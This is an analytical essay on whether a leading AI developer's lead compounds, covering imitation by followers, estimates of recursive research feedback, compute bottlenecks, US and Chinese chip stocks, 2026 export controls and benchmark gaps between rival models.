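The calibration puts the follower's own research at 13 per cent of the leader's pace even when both have equally capable models, which looks doubtful. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace, so 13 per cent is what a follower would achieve with only 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Epoch AI uses a much smaller gap, about tenfold, to describe developers that are short of compute. By Gan's rule, a tenth of the compute would give about 32 per cent of the leader's pace. At that pace, by interpolation between the cases Gan reports, copying would supply a little over half of the follower's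 progress, and the follower would catch a halted leader in eight or nine months. However, weaker researchers or less experience might account for the rest of the difference in pace.

### When copying is fast and the gap still grows

The short formulas hold a and v constant, so they leave out the feedback behind the compounding view. The full model includes it. The same compute produces ten times as much progress at the top of Gan's 0-to-1 capability scale as at the bottom.

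Gan's equations, run with the fitted values and both sides at full speed, give a mixed result for the imitation view. When the leader reaches 1, the follower is at only about 0.35. The gap has grown roughly elevenfold, even though copying alone would close about a tenth of it each month. But the follower's lag in time has fallen from six months to just under five.

So on these assumptions the follower's lag shrinks when measured in months, but the follower falls far behind in capability. Given the same compute, research would be about 14 per cent faster with the leader's models than with the follower's at the start, and more than four times as fast at the end. Someone who expects imitation to keep rivals close therefore has to assume a higher δ than Gan's, or weaker research feedback.

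Holding δ constant is a strong assumption, because it means that a follower twice as far behind learns twice as much each month. If copying costs rise as the follower catches up, as Barro and Sala-i-Martin assume, the last part of the catch-up would be slower. Bostrom's worry that followers may no longer understand the leader's methods applies when the gap is wide. If δ falls sharply at that point, imitation may keep a close follower near the leader but do little for one further behind.

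### Drawing level and getting ahead

The follower ends up ahead in Whitfill's argument, but in Gan's calibration it catches the leader only if the leader has stopped or slowed down a great deal. Whitfill and Gan agree about the value of the leader's tools. In Gan's model, research productivity depends on how capable a side's AI is, regardless of how the side got it. A follower that has caught up by copying therefore does research with models as good as the leader's. It then has nothing left to copy and has to rely on its own chips and staff.

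In the calibration these are weak, and the leader is very hard to overtake. If both sides' compute grows at the same rate, the leader can cut the share of its compute spent on capability research from 50 per cent to about 0.9 per cent and still stay ahead indefinitely. Gan also considers a leader that halts for three years while the follower continues. The follower passes it during the halt, but the leader then restarts and still reaches the top of the scale first, about four months later.

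In Gan's model, compute grows on a fixed schedule whatever either side spends, so the money that Whitfill's follower saves has no effect. If the follower spent its savings on more chips, a would rise and could exceed v. The disagreement therefore depends partly on whether copying saves much money. Epoch AI found that the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI still use much more compute on experiments than on final training runs, so copying has not spared them the cost of research. It concluded that such companies have a chance of overtaking only if they innovate faster themselves, though catching up first makes this easier.

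Cameron's *Catch-Up and Leapfrog between the USA and Japan* (1998) describes the same change for countries. A follower can grow by imitation and investment, but as the gap narrows it has to do more formal research and may slow down. Followers have still overtaken leaders. Abramovitz found dramatic shifts in countries' productivity rankings over the century of catch-up he studied.

A follower whose own research is nearly as fast as the leader's is much better placed than the follower in Gan's calibration. Two American companies with similar compute, hiring from the same pool of researchers, might have almost equal values of a and v. Copying would then bring the follower close to level with the leader, and a small improvement in its own research could put it ahead.

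## Whether AI speeds up AI research enough to widen a lead

If two rivals learn only from their own research, a lead compounds when the feedback exponent p is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. No one has measured p directly, so economists estimate it from how much work earlier improvements in AI took or how much AI now helps the people who do that work.

### The research equation

Most estimates start from the growth model behind Ord's formula for p, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

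dA/dt = c L^λ A^(1−β)

For AI, A is usually software efficiency, meaning how much an AI system can do with a given amount of computing. L is the number of researchers, c is a constant, λ again represents overlapping work, and β again represents ideas getting harder to find. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make only twice as much progress. If β is 1, a fixed number of researchers adds the same amount of efficiency every year, which is a shrinking percentage of the total.

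With a fixed number of human researchers, p is therefore 1 − β, which is below 1. With full automation, the number of researchers becomes L = CA, where C is the stock of chips that run them. The equation is then

dA/dt = c C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

This raises p to 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 when λ/β is above 1.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Economists can estimate r before AI automates anything. In Jones's equation, the percentage growth rate of efficiency, A, is proportional to L^λ/A^β, where L is research effort. If that rate has held steady, L^λ and A^β must have grown equally fast, so r equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of L.

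*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) illustrates the threshold with AI researchers that each write one paper a month. One AI takes two months to write the two papers needed to double its efficiency, and the same hardware can then run two AIs. If the next doubling takes three papers, the two AIs finish in a month and a half and progress speeds up, but if it takes six, they need three months and progress slows down.

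The letter r causes some confusion in this literature. Ord uses it for p, while Eth and Davidson use it for λ/β, as do most of the others. The two are linked by

p − 1 = β(r − 1)

so they are always on the same side of 1, but they are equal only if β is 1. If r is 1.5 and β is 0.4, for example, p is only 1.2, and a lead compounds much more slowly than the value of r might lead one to expect.

### Estimates from past research

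Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They measured research effort by counting published papers, and measured its results using existing estimates of how quickly the computing needed for a given performance had fallen. Their central estimates run from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models highest. But these estimates are very uncertain. The 90 per cent interval for reinforcement learning runs from 0.4 to 2.7, and only the interval for language models lies wholly above 1.

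Counting language papers is a poor way to measure research effort because it leaves out relevant work in other fields. For example, language models depend on a technique called residual connections, which owes a lot to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, based on OpenAI's staff and computing from 2022 to 2025. Their figures imply that research inputs grew at about 1.15 a year in logarithmic terms, slightly faster than software efficiency at 1.1, so r is about 0.96. This method has a similar flaw because it ignores what OpenAI learned from everyone else.

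Chan and colleagues used the paper-based estimates to work out how fast progress might accelerate after full automation. Their averages across the three fields give a λ of 1.40, a β of 1.01 and so a p of 1.39. If the first doubling of efficiency takes four and a half months, each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before, and progress is ten times faster after about 17 months. This assumes that nothing else slows progress.

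A λ of 1.40 is strange, however, because λ is supposed to capture the work researchers duplicate, and a value above 1 means that doubling their number more than doubles their output. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, p would be 1.28, and the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months. That is still very fast, but the estimate depends heavily on the split between λ and β, which the data do little to determine.

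The estimates of r may also be too high, because they come from years in which computing grew very quickly. Some of the progress that economists credit to better software may have been possible only because developers had more chips. But the estimates also mostly leave out improvements that developers make after the main training run, which could make them too low. Chan and colleagues list errors in both directions and don't claim to know which are larger.

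### How strong the feedback is today

Those estimates describe what would happen if AI did all the research. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asked whether the feedback is already strong enough to keep accelerating progress while people still do part of the work. (Their "total elasticity" is p, and their "return to research" is r.)

They assumed that software efficiency and research inputs both triple every year, which makes r equal to 1. They measured capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises by about 6.5 points when training compute grows 2.7-fold, and they assumed that a 2.7-fold gain in software efficiency has the same effect. For the acceleration to sustain itself, those 6.5 points must make research at least 2.7 times as productive, which is a gain of about 15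 per cent per point.

The actual figure seems to be lower than the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out alongside the company's first coding agent in February 2025. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's engineers said that Claude made them about four times as productive. That is a compounded gain of 9 per cent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

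But 9 per cent is an average, and the latest points probably helped more than the first. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be 19 per cent, which is above the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold. If that is right and research inputs grow at the same rate as before, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold only about 7 per cent. Their central calculation puts p below 1 today, but it would not take a very large error to reverse that.

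The AI companies have published other figures that sound more dramatic:

- Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024.
- OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing that goes to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months.
- In an Anthropic comparison from April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for models from 2025.

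None of these figures measures the increase in research progress, and more code may just mean longer code. A 100-fold increase could raise a share from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent, and Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on how much companies spend on running AI for research. Survey estimates of the benefit also vary. Technical workers surveyed by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, well below the figure from Anthropic's engineers.

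### Experiments that need computing power

Researchers test ideas by training models, which takes chips as well as people. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only about a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest went into experiments. Jones's equation leaves out the computing that experiments need.

Ho and Whitfill guess that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. In the simplest standard formula, adding 1 per cent more researchers without adding chips then increases research effort by only a third of a per cent. So p becomes 1 + λ/3 − β, and r has to be above 3, rather than above 1, for research to keep speeding up. All their central estimates are below 3. If this correction is right, fully automated research would still be faster than human research, but it would slow down over time and the leader's percentage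 advantage would shrink.

In that formula, extra researchers always help a little. If experiments are harder to replace, there is a limit to what even unlimited researchers can do. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* examines a formula in which unlimited AI researchers of superhuman ability would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. As a developer approaches such a limit, better software adds less to its research effort, and p falls back towards 1 − β. A lead could therefore compound for a while and then begin to shrink, even with research fully automated.

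Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well researchers can substitute for experimental computing, using changes in the relative prices of the two. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion if useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. No one knows whether they have to. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

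Eth and Davidson are more optimistic, because better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. But if developers use the same algorithms to train larger frontier models, and experiments have to grow with those models, the experiments will need as much compute as before. Developers can already predict the results of large training runs from small ones to some extent, and getting better at this would help more.

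Work by Hans Gundlach and colleagues gives another reason for caution. They retrained older kinds of AI model with and without particular innovations, and found that many of the gains depend on scale. They estimate that training efficiency improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, helps a great deal at large scale but little at small scale.

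Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the extreme case with a formula in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either compute or algorithmic quality, whichever is smaller. With compute fixed at 10, raising algorithmic quality from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising it further to 1,000 adds nothing. A leader with better algorithms would stay at 100 until it got more chips, while a follower with the same number of chips caught up. A rival with more chips would have a higher limit.

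### Tasks that resist automation

Suppose coding takes 40 per cent of a researcher's time and AI makes it instantaneous. The researcher then works only about 1.67 times as fast, because the other 60 per cent takes as long as before. This is one reason AI can write most of a company's code without increasing its research output several times over.

Ho and Whitfill's estimates avoid this problem by assuming that AI can already do everything. Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) instead models automation as it spreads from task to task. It defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency as how much AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing. In the model, an acceleration sustains itself only if both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, people become the bottleneck on the tasks that AI can't do.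 If only capability improves, the same AI workforce has to cover more and more tasks.

Each condition has its own r, and the lower of the two determines whether p eventually exceeds 1. For efficiency, Tadepalli gets an r of 1.07 by dividing logarithmic growth of 0.92 a year by growth of 0.86 in research staff.

For capability, he uses METR's measurements of the longest tasks, by the time they take people, that AI completes in half of its attempts. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46 per cent of the growth to software. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling automates about 60 per cent of the work that people still do. This gives a figure of 3.45, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

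When Tadepalli varied all his inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 per cent of simulations. He says this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because he chose the ranges to cover the published evidence. Estimates of efficiency growth alone differ by a factor of ten. His model also leaves out experimental computing, so it shows whether there would be enough AI labour but not whether there would be enough chips to test the ideas it produced.

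*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) also considers feedback loops outside software. Better AI can help design chips, and it can increase economic output, which pays for more research. These loops reinforce one another, so growth can become explosive even if no single loop is strong enough to cause it alone. In one simulation, AI fully automates software research but only 5 per cent of the work in other sectors, and output still approaches infinity within six years. Tasks that resist automation do not prevent this if automation advances fast enough. But loops that run through factories and investment are much slower than the software loop, so they matter less to a follower that is only a few months behind.

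The table applies some of these estimates to a rivalry in which the leader starts 10 per cent ahead, both sides have the same resources and learn only from their own research, and β is 1, so p equals r. The last column gives the lead after the follower has improved tenfold.

| Source | Basis | r or its equivalent | Lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language-model papers | 1.89 | 207% |
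| Ho and Whitfill | Computer-vision papers | 1.26 | 19% |
| Tadepalli | Efficiency, the lower of his two figures | 1.07 | 12% |
| Ho and Whitfill | OpenAI's staff and computing | 0.96 | 9% |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language-model papers, with computing fixed | 0.63 | 4% |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Today's partly automated research | 0.56 | 4% |

A small lead becomes very large over this range only under the highest estimate. An r slightly above 1 is enough for an intelligence explosion in the mathematical sense, but two close rivals could stay close through much of it.

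The leader might also pull far ahead in coding and mathematics but gain much less in other fields. Cunningham and colleagues point out that AI could become extremely good at improving algorithms, where it can check its results quickly, without improving as much at work that is harder to check.

### The time to go once round the loop

These equations leave out the time that each round of improvement takes, which Ord calls the generation time. It can be seconds for an AI that rewrites the software tools around itself, months for a new way of training models, or decades for a new way of making chips. The very short rounds probably stop producing improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same.

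Generation time, the time one round of self-improvement takes, is different from doubling time. An AI that quadruples in capability every two months has the same doubling time as one that doubles every month, but it completes half as many rounds. Growth can reach infinity by a fixed date only if the generation time shrinks towards zero as well as the doubling time.

Ord gives an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, in which computers do the research that makes computers faster. The first doubling of speed takes two years, the second takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, so speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the pattern changes after three and a half years. Speed then doubles every three months, which is extremely fast, but the growth rate no longer rises.

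Training is the most obvious source of such a limit in AI, since a large run can take three months or more. Developers can shorten a run by training more efficiently, or avoid a new one by improving an existing model after its main run. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much either approach can help.

Separate rounds also mean that a very close follower is level with the leader part of the time. If each round takes three months and the follower is one month behind, the leader has a better model for one month in every three, and the two are level for the other two. The leader gets two rounds ahead only if its lead grows to more than three months. Equations that treat progress as continuous leave this out, so they may overstate how useful very small leads are.

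### What ends the divergence

If both rivals follow the same path, with the follower a fixed time behind, the gap in the logarithm of their capabilities equals the leader's average growth rate during that lag multiplied by the length of the lag. The gap therefore widens only while the growth rate is rising.

Once both rivals have reached the same maximum growth rate g, the ratio between them freezes at

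e^(g × lag)

In Solomonoff's example with the three-month limit, the leader is at first about 1.2 times as fast as a follower six months behind. The ratio rises as the rounds get shorter. It reaches 4 after four years, when the follower also reaches the maximum rate, and stays there because six months is then enough time for two doublings.

If the leader can use AI to speed up its own research more quickly than the follower can, perhaps because it has more chips, the logarithmic gap between them keeps growing by the difference between their two rates.

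A ceiling on capability has a stronger effect. A common way to model one is to let growth slow down as capability x approaches a maximum M:

dx/dt = gx(1 − x/M)

Let u = x/(M − x), which compares what a rival has achieved with what it still has left to gain. In this model u grows at the constant rate g all the way to the ceiling, so the leader's u is always e^(g × lag) times the follower's. If we call that multiple E, the ratio between their capabilities is

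(E + u)/(1 + u)

where u is the leader's. Far below the ceiling u is close to zero and the ratio is close to E. Near the ceiling u becomes very large and the ratio approaches 1.

| Leader's progress towards the ceiling | Ratio if E is 4 | Ratio if E is 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 | 63 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 33 |
| 90% | 1.3 | 7.3 |
| 99% | 1.03 | 1.6 |

The follower therefore catches up because the leader has little left to gain, even if the follower copies nothing and works no faster. But this may take a long time. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* assumes that, after full automation, software could become between a million and ten quadrillion times as efficient before it reaches its limits. If efficiency doubled every three months, reaching those limits would take roughly 5 to 13 years, and for most of that time a follower six months behind would face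 a leader whose software was four times as efficient.

The two sides might not face the same limit, either. Ord distinguishes limits set by the type of chip, the type of algorithm and the available training data, all of which could be far below the limits of intelligence itself. A leader that reaches one of these limits first can start looking for a way past it while the follower is still catching up. If the leader finds one and keeps it secret, the gap can open again.

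## Whether unequal computing power limits a lead or protects it

A ceiling on what software can do would eventually bring the rivals level, but a shortage of chips may slow the leader long before that. The same shortage makes owning most of the chips more valuable. So both the leader's total compute and its margin over the follower matter.

### Scarce chips and unequal stocks

Suppose a leader automates its research and so gains the equivalent of 100 times as many researchers, but gets no more chips. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill guess, total effort rises only about 4.6-fold, which gives the follower more time to copy the leader's methods or buy chips of its own. The leader can't quickly buy enough chips to make up the difference, either. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a collection of hardware data, shows the computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter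 growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Under Gan's square-root rule, quadrupling research compute doubles the speed of research. A follower with a quarter of the leader's compute therefore advances at half the leader's pace, even if it has just copied the leader's best model. If p is 1 and the leader's capability doubles every six months, the follower's doubles every twelve. After two years, the leader is 16 times as capable as at the start and the follower only 4 times, which the leader reached a year earlier.

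The gap opens even if the research feedback is weak. When p is below 1 a head start fades, but the effect of a permanent advantage in compute does not. If neither side learns from the other, the ratio between their capabilities moves towards

(ratio of research speeds)^(1/(1 − p))

and stays there. If the leader's research is twice as fast for the same model, the ratio settles at 4 when p is 0.5 and at 32 when p is 0.8. When p is 1 or more it never settles.

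The square root in Gan's rule is an assumption. If the leader had ten times the follower's compute, its research would be 3.2 times as fast under Gan's exponent of 0.5, 1.6 times as fast with an exponent of 0.2, and ten times as fast if speed were proportional to compute. The exponent is high when researchers need large experiments. So anyone who expects a shortage of compute to prevent an intelligence explosion should also expect a larger stock of chips to protect a lead.

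### How much compute each country has

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72 per cent of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips that China makes itself. The estimate, based on customs records and domestic production figures, gives the United States about seven times as much compute as China.

Analysts add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents". As ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains, they divide a chip's peak number of operations per second by that of Nvidia's 2022 chip, the H100. This leaves out memory and software, which affect how much of the peak a developer can use. Epoch AI thinks the figures overstate what chips from the Chinese company Huawei can do, since Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. But memory speed matters more than peak operations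 for some of the work of running a model, and Huawei's newest chip may match Nvidia's B300 in memory speed per dollar.

A bigger problem is that we can't tell who uses a chip from its location. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners* records ownership instead, but most leading AI developers don't own the chips they use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. If China rented a tenth of those, it would add 900,000 to its stock of around two million.

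Even the size of that stock is uncertain, because much of it was smuggled. Epoch AI estimates that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. Its median estimate of 660,000 would be about a third of China's total.

The imbalance looks larger in new production. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 880,000 H100-equivalents in 2026 and Nvidia 23 million. Huawei's output would be just under 4 per cent of Nvidia's, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of the estimate. The Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cites Institute for Progress figures that show a wider gap, with the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips coming from the United States in 2026 and 62,000 to 160,000 from Huawei.

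The table converts these estimates into research speed with Gan's square-root rule, assuming that both sides have equally good models and use the same share of their compute for research.

| Comparison | Chinese compute as a share of American | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| All AI chips installed since 2022 | 14% | 37% |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre and SpaceX's Colossus 2, the world's largest | 7% | 26% |
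| Huawei's and Nvidia's production in 2026 | 3.8% | 20% |
| Huawei's and all US production in 2026 | 0.9–2.3% | 9–15% |

### Gan's follower compared with China

Gan's follower moves at 13 per cent of the leader's pace, which implies that it has 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute. Only one row of the table shows a share that low. That row compares one Chinese company's output with that of the whole American industry, and it leaves out every chip that China has bought, smuggled or rented. It doesn't describe China in 2026, though it might describe China after several years without foreign chips.

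The installed stock suggests a pace of 37 per cent. By interpolation between the cases Gan reports, copying would then supply a little under half of the follower's progress instead of 81 per cent, and the follower would catch a halted leader in about eight months instead of twelve. With equal compute and no copying, it would need 4.4 months.

Gan's figure looks more plausible if research speed is proportional to compute, because 14 per cent of the compute then gives 14 per cent of the pace. Gan would then have to refit the rest of the model, which also uses the square root. The figure may also fit a single small company. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

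National totals can also mislead in the other direction, because no American developer controls all of the country's compute. If four developers shared it equally, each would have 18 per cent of the compute in Epoch AI's count. A Chinese project that pooled all of China's 10 per cent would have more than half as much as any of them and would work at about three-quarters of their pace. This is an upper limit for the Chinese project, because China would have to divert those chips from all their other uses.

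The split between copying and research also affects which policies protect a lead. In Gan's constant-speed formula, a small cut in the follower's own research speed lengthens the time it needs to catch a leader that has stopped, and the increase is proportional to the follower's lag. For a small cut in copying, the increase is proportional to the catch-up time minus the lag. With a lag of six months and a catch-up time of twelve, a 10 per cent cut in either adds about 0.6 months. If the catch-up time is only eight months, the cut in research still adds 0.6 months, but the cut in copying adds just 0.2. In that case, chip restrictions help the leader more than secrecy does, although cutting research speed by 10 per cent requires a 19 per cent cut in compute.

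### Export controls at the end of 2026

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022 and has often changed the rules. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the controls, allowed sales of Nvidia's H200 under conditions that include independent testing in the United States. BIS argued that such sales would strengthen the American technology industry. A few months later, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reported that the shipments had stalled in regulatory limbo.

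Chip sales to Chinese companies outside China already needed a licence under a November 2023 rule, which BIS reaffirmed in May 2026, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. But Chinese companies could still rent chips. A new rule, in force since 19 November 2026, is meant to close this route. BIS (2026) says its purpose is to bring remote access into line with the controls on physical shipments.

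Morrison Foerster's legal guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that suppliers need a licence to export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s, which is enough for small experiments but far too little to train a leading model. Data centres that share work over a network count as one. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their use changes, so a supplier can't avoid it by selling to an innocent customer first.

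The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts American companies. Data centres that already served large Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence, so any effect on Chinese AI models is still mostly a prediction.

### What Chinese developers could lose

The most specific predictions come from unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot AI, a leading Chinese developer, reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas compute. If releases keep pace with research, the square-root rule implies that about three-quarters of Moonshot's compute is overseas. Zhipu AI (also called Z.AI) had planned to release a model with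 about 3 trillion parameters in November. One source blamed the delay partly on American developers' defences against distillation and said the new rule could push the launch into 2027.

The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* is similarly bleak. However, Z.AI released a smaller model in November, with 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. If so, Z.AI has partly made up for its lack of compute with better engineering.

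Data centres in Asia have begun to approach American clients to replace the Chinese companies that stop renting their chips, according to The Business Times, and the price of renting a B300 fell by 7 per cent in the weeks after the end of October. If American developers take over this capacity, the leader gains the compute that the follower loses.

Smuggling is harder to stop with a licensing rule. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. Epoch AI's broader estimate of smuggling draws mainly on public indictments and press reports, which miss undetected smuggling. Even stopping all smuggling would have a moderate effect, because a follower that loses a third of its compute does research only about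 18 per cent more slowly under the square-root rule.

### Whether controls speed up China's own chip industry

The main argument against export controls is that they create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to grow from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware, while sales of Nvidia's H200 in China have stalled. TechInsights' *The $100 Billion Question* (2026) suggests that tighter controls might lead China to commit fully to its own chips, producing up to twice as many wafers and using more advanced packaging to make up for older manufacturing technology.

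Making more chips each year doesn't necessarily narrow a gap in computing power. The Council on Foreign Relations examined what it considers a very optimistic case for Huawei, in which the company makes 800,000 AI chips in 2025, two million in 2026 and four million in 2027. Huawei's output would still fall from 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power to 4 and then 2 per cent, because Nvidia is also making more chips and its chips are improving faster.

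China may have enough chip factories. The research firm SemiAnalysis calculates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could produce tens of millions of processors a year for Huawei if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But China is short of high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit next to the processor and feed it data. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, but that Chinese suppliers can provide this memory for only about 240,000 of them. Half of the 1.5 million use slower memory, and the rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei has stockpiled or smuggled. The stockpile will probably run out this year.

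*Escape Velocity*, by the technology consultancy Futurum, is more optimistic about China and puts its high-bandwidth memory one generation behind. Epoch AI puts it two generations behind, but Epoch's forecast depends more on the volume of memory. It expects Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in compute per gigabyte grows from nearly threefold to ninefold. With Chinese memory alone, Huawei would stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's output through 2028. Smuggling in ten times as much memory as it gets domestically would raise that to only about 11 per cent.

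Huawei plans to catch up in the longer run by stacking layers of processor circuits, but the first AI chip made this way is not due until 2030. The controls could therefore weaken China's AI in the 2020s and strengthen its chip industry in the 2030s. Whether that helps the United States overall depends on whether it can turn a lead into a lasting advantage before the Chinese chips arrive.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

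Anthropic's *2028*, a policy paper from May 2026, argues that an advantage in computing power protects a lead. A developer with more chips can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, the paper argues, and the better models then help to build their successors, which makes the lead durable. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and would benefit from the restrictions it recommends, so its forecasts deserve some suspicion.

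In the first scenario, the United States enforces its controls, closes off overseas compute and stops distillation. By 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. In the second, it leaves these routes open or relaxes the controls. Chinese models are then only a few months behind, and China may gain more from AI overall because it adopts the technology faster.

Anthropic cites an estimate that stricter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times China's compute. Under the square-root rule, Chinese research would run at 30 per cent of the American pace. If a follower starts six months behind, works at that pace and copies nothing, after 18 months it will be nearly 19 months behind, well inside Anthropic's range, provided the leader's speed stays constant. But if copying raises the follower's pace to 80 per cent, it will be less than ten months behind. The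 first scenario therefore depends at least as much on stopping imitation as on restricting chips.

The paper doesn't cover a future in which the United States tightens its controls and China stays close anyway. That future is plausible, because Anthropic itself put the American lead at only "several months" despite the large difference in compute. Anthropic attributes the narrow lead to smuggling, overseas data centres and distillation, along with China's very good researchers.

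A shortage of chips might also make those researchers more inventive. Epoch AI notes that developers with little compute have a strong reason to try risky ideas that could save a lot of it, whereas a failed experiment wastes more compute at a company whose training runs are many times larger. Anthropic replies that such innovations have not been enough so far, and that better algorithms multiply compute instead of replacing it. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a tenfold difference in compute is still tenfold. Leading American developers can copy Chinese ideas too, particularly when Chinese companies publish their models.

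### Electricity

Anthropic concedes that China has abundant and cheap energy. This helps a country that has to use less efficient chips, because it can run more of them for longer. But for now, China's shortage of chips is much worse than its shortage of power. Even if Chinese chips needed five times as much electricity for the same work, a stock with a seventh of America's compute would use less electricity than America's.

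Cheap power would matter more if American companies had chips that they couldn't power. If the United States could run only half its chips while China ran all of its own, the American advantage would fall from about sevenfold to less than fourfold. The pace of Chinese research would rise from 37 to 53 per cent of the American pace without any new Chinese chips.

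## How close rival developers have stayed since 2023, and why

China has about a seventh of America's AI compute, yet its best models have usually been less than a year behind the best American ones. The leading American companies are even closer to each other, and they keep overtaking one another. This record begins with OpenAI's GPT-4 in March 2023, so it mostly covers years when people still did nearly all AI research.

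### Turning test scores into months

On Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks, GPT-4 scores about 126 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score has since risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A six-month lag equals about 7 points at the faster rate and 3 at the slower one.

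The US government runs its own tests through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which treats AI models like students sitting the same exam. In its statistical model, the chance that an AI model of capability θ solves a task of difficulty d is

1/(1 + e^−(θ − d))

CAISI estimates every θ and d from the full table of results and reports capability on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. In spring 2026, CAISI (2026) scored DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, at 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260, which makes GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task about 14 times as high. V4 Pro was roughly level with GPT-5, so CAISI put the lag at eight months.

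### The leading American companies

In May 2026, Epoch AI scored OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 158 on its index, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 157, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 at 156 and Meta's Muse Spark at 155. The 3-point spread equals less than three months of progress. Each score has an uncertainty range of ten points or more, so the index can't reliably rank the four.

First place has changed hands several times. Google narrowly led in March 2025, OpenAI from April, Google again in November and OpenAI again in December. In August 2025 Anthropic's best public model was about 5 points, or four to five months, behind GPT-5. By October 2026 Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was tied for first with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166, which put Google closer to the top than it had been since February.

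Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 in November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). That is 8 points above Gemini 4 Argon, or about seven months of progress at the usual rate. A single release can open a gap between two American companies as wide as the usual one between the United States and China. So far, no company has kept such a lead for long, which counts against strong compounding among developers with similar resources.

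### Chinese and American models

Every model at the top of the index from 2023 to the end of 2025 was American. Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and that the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

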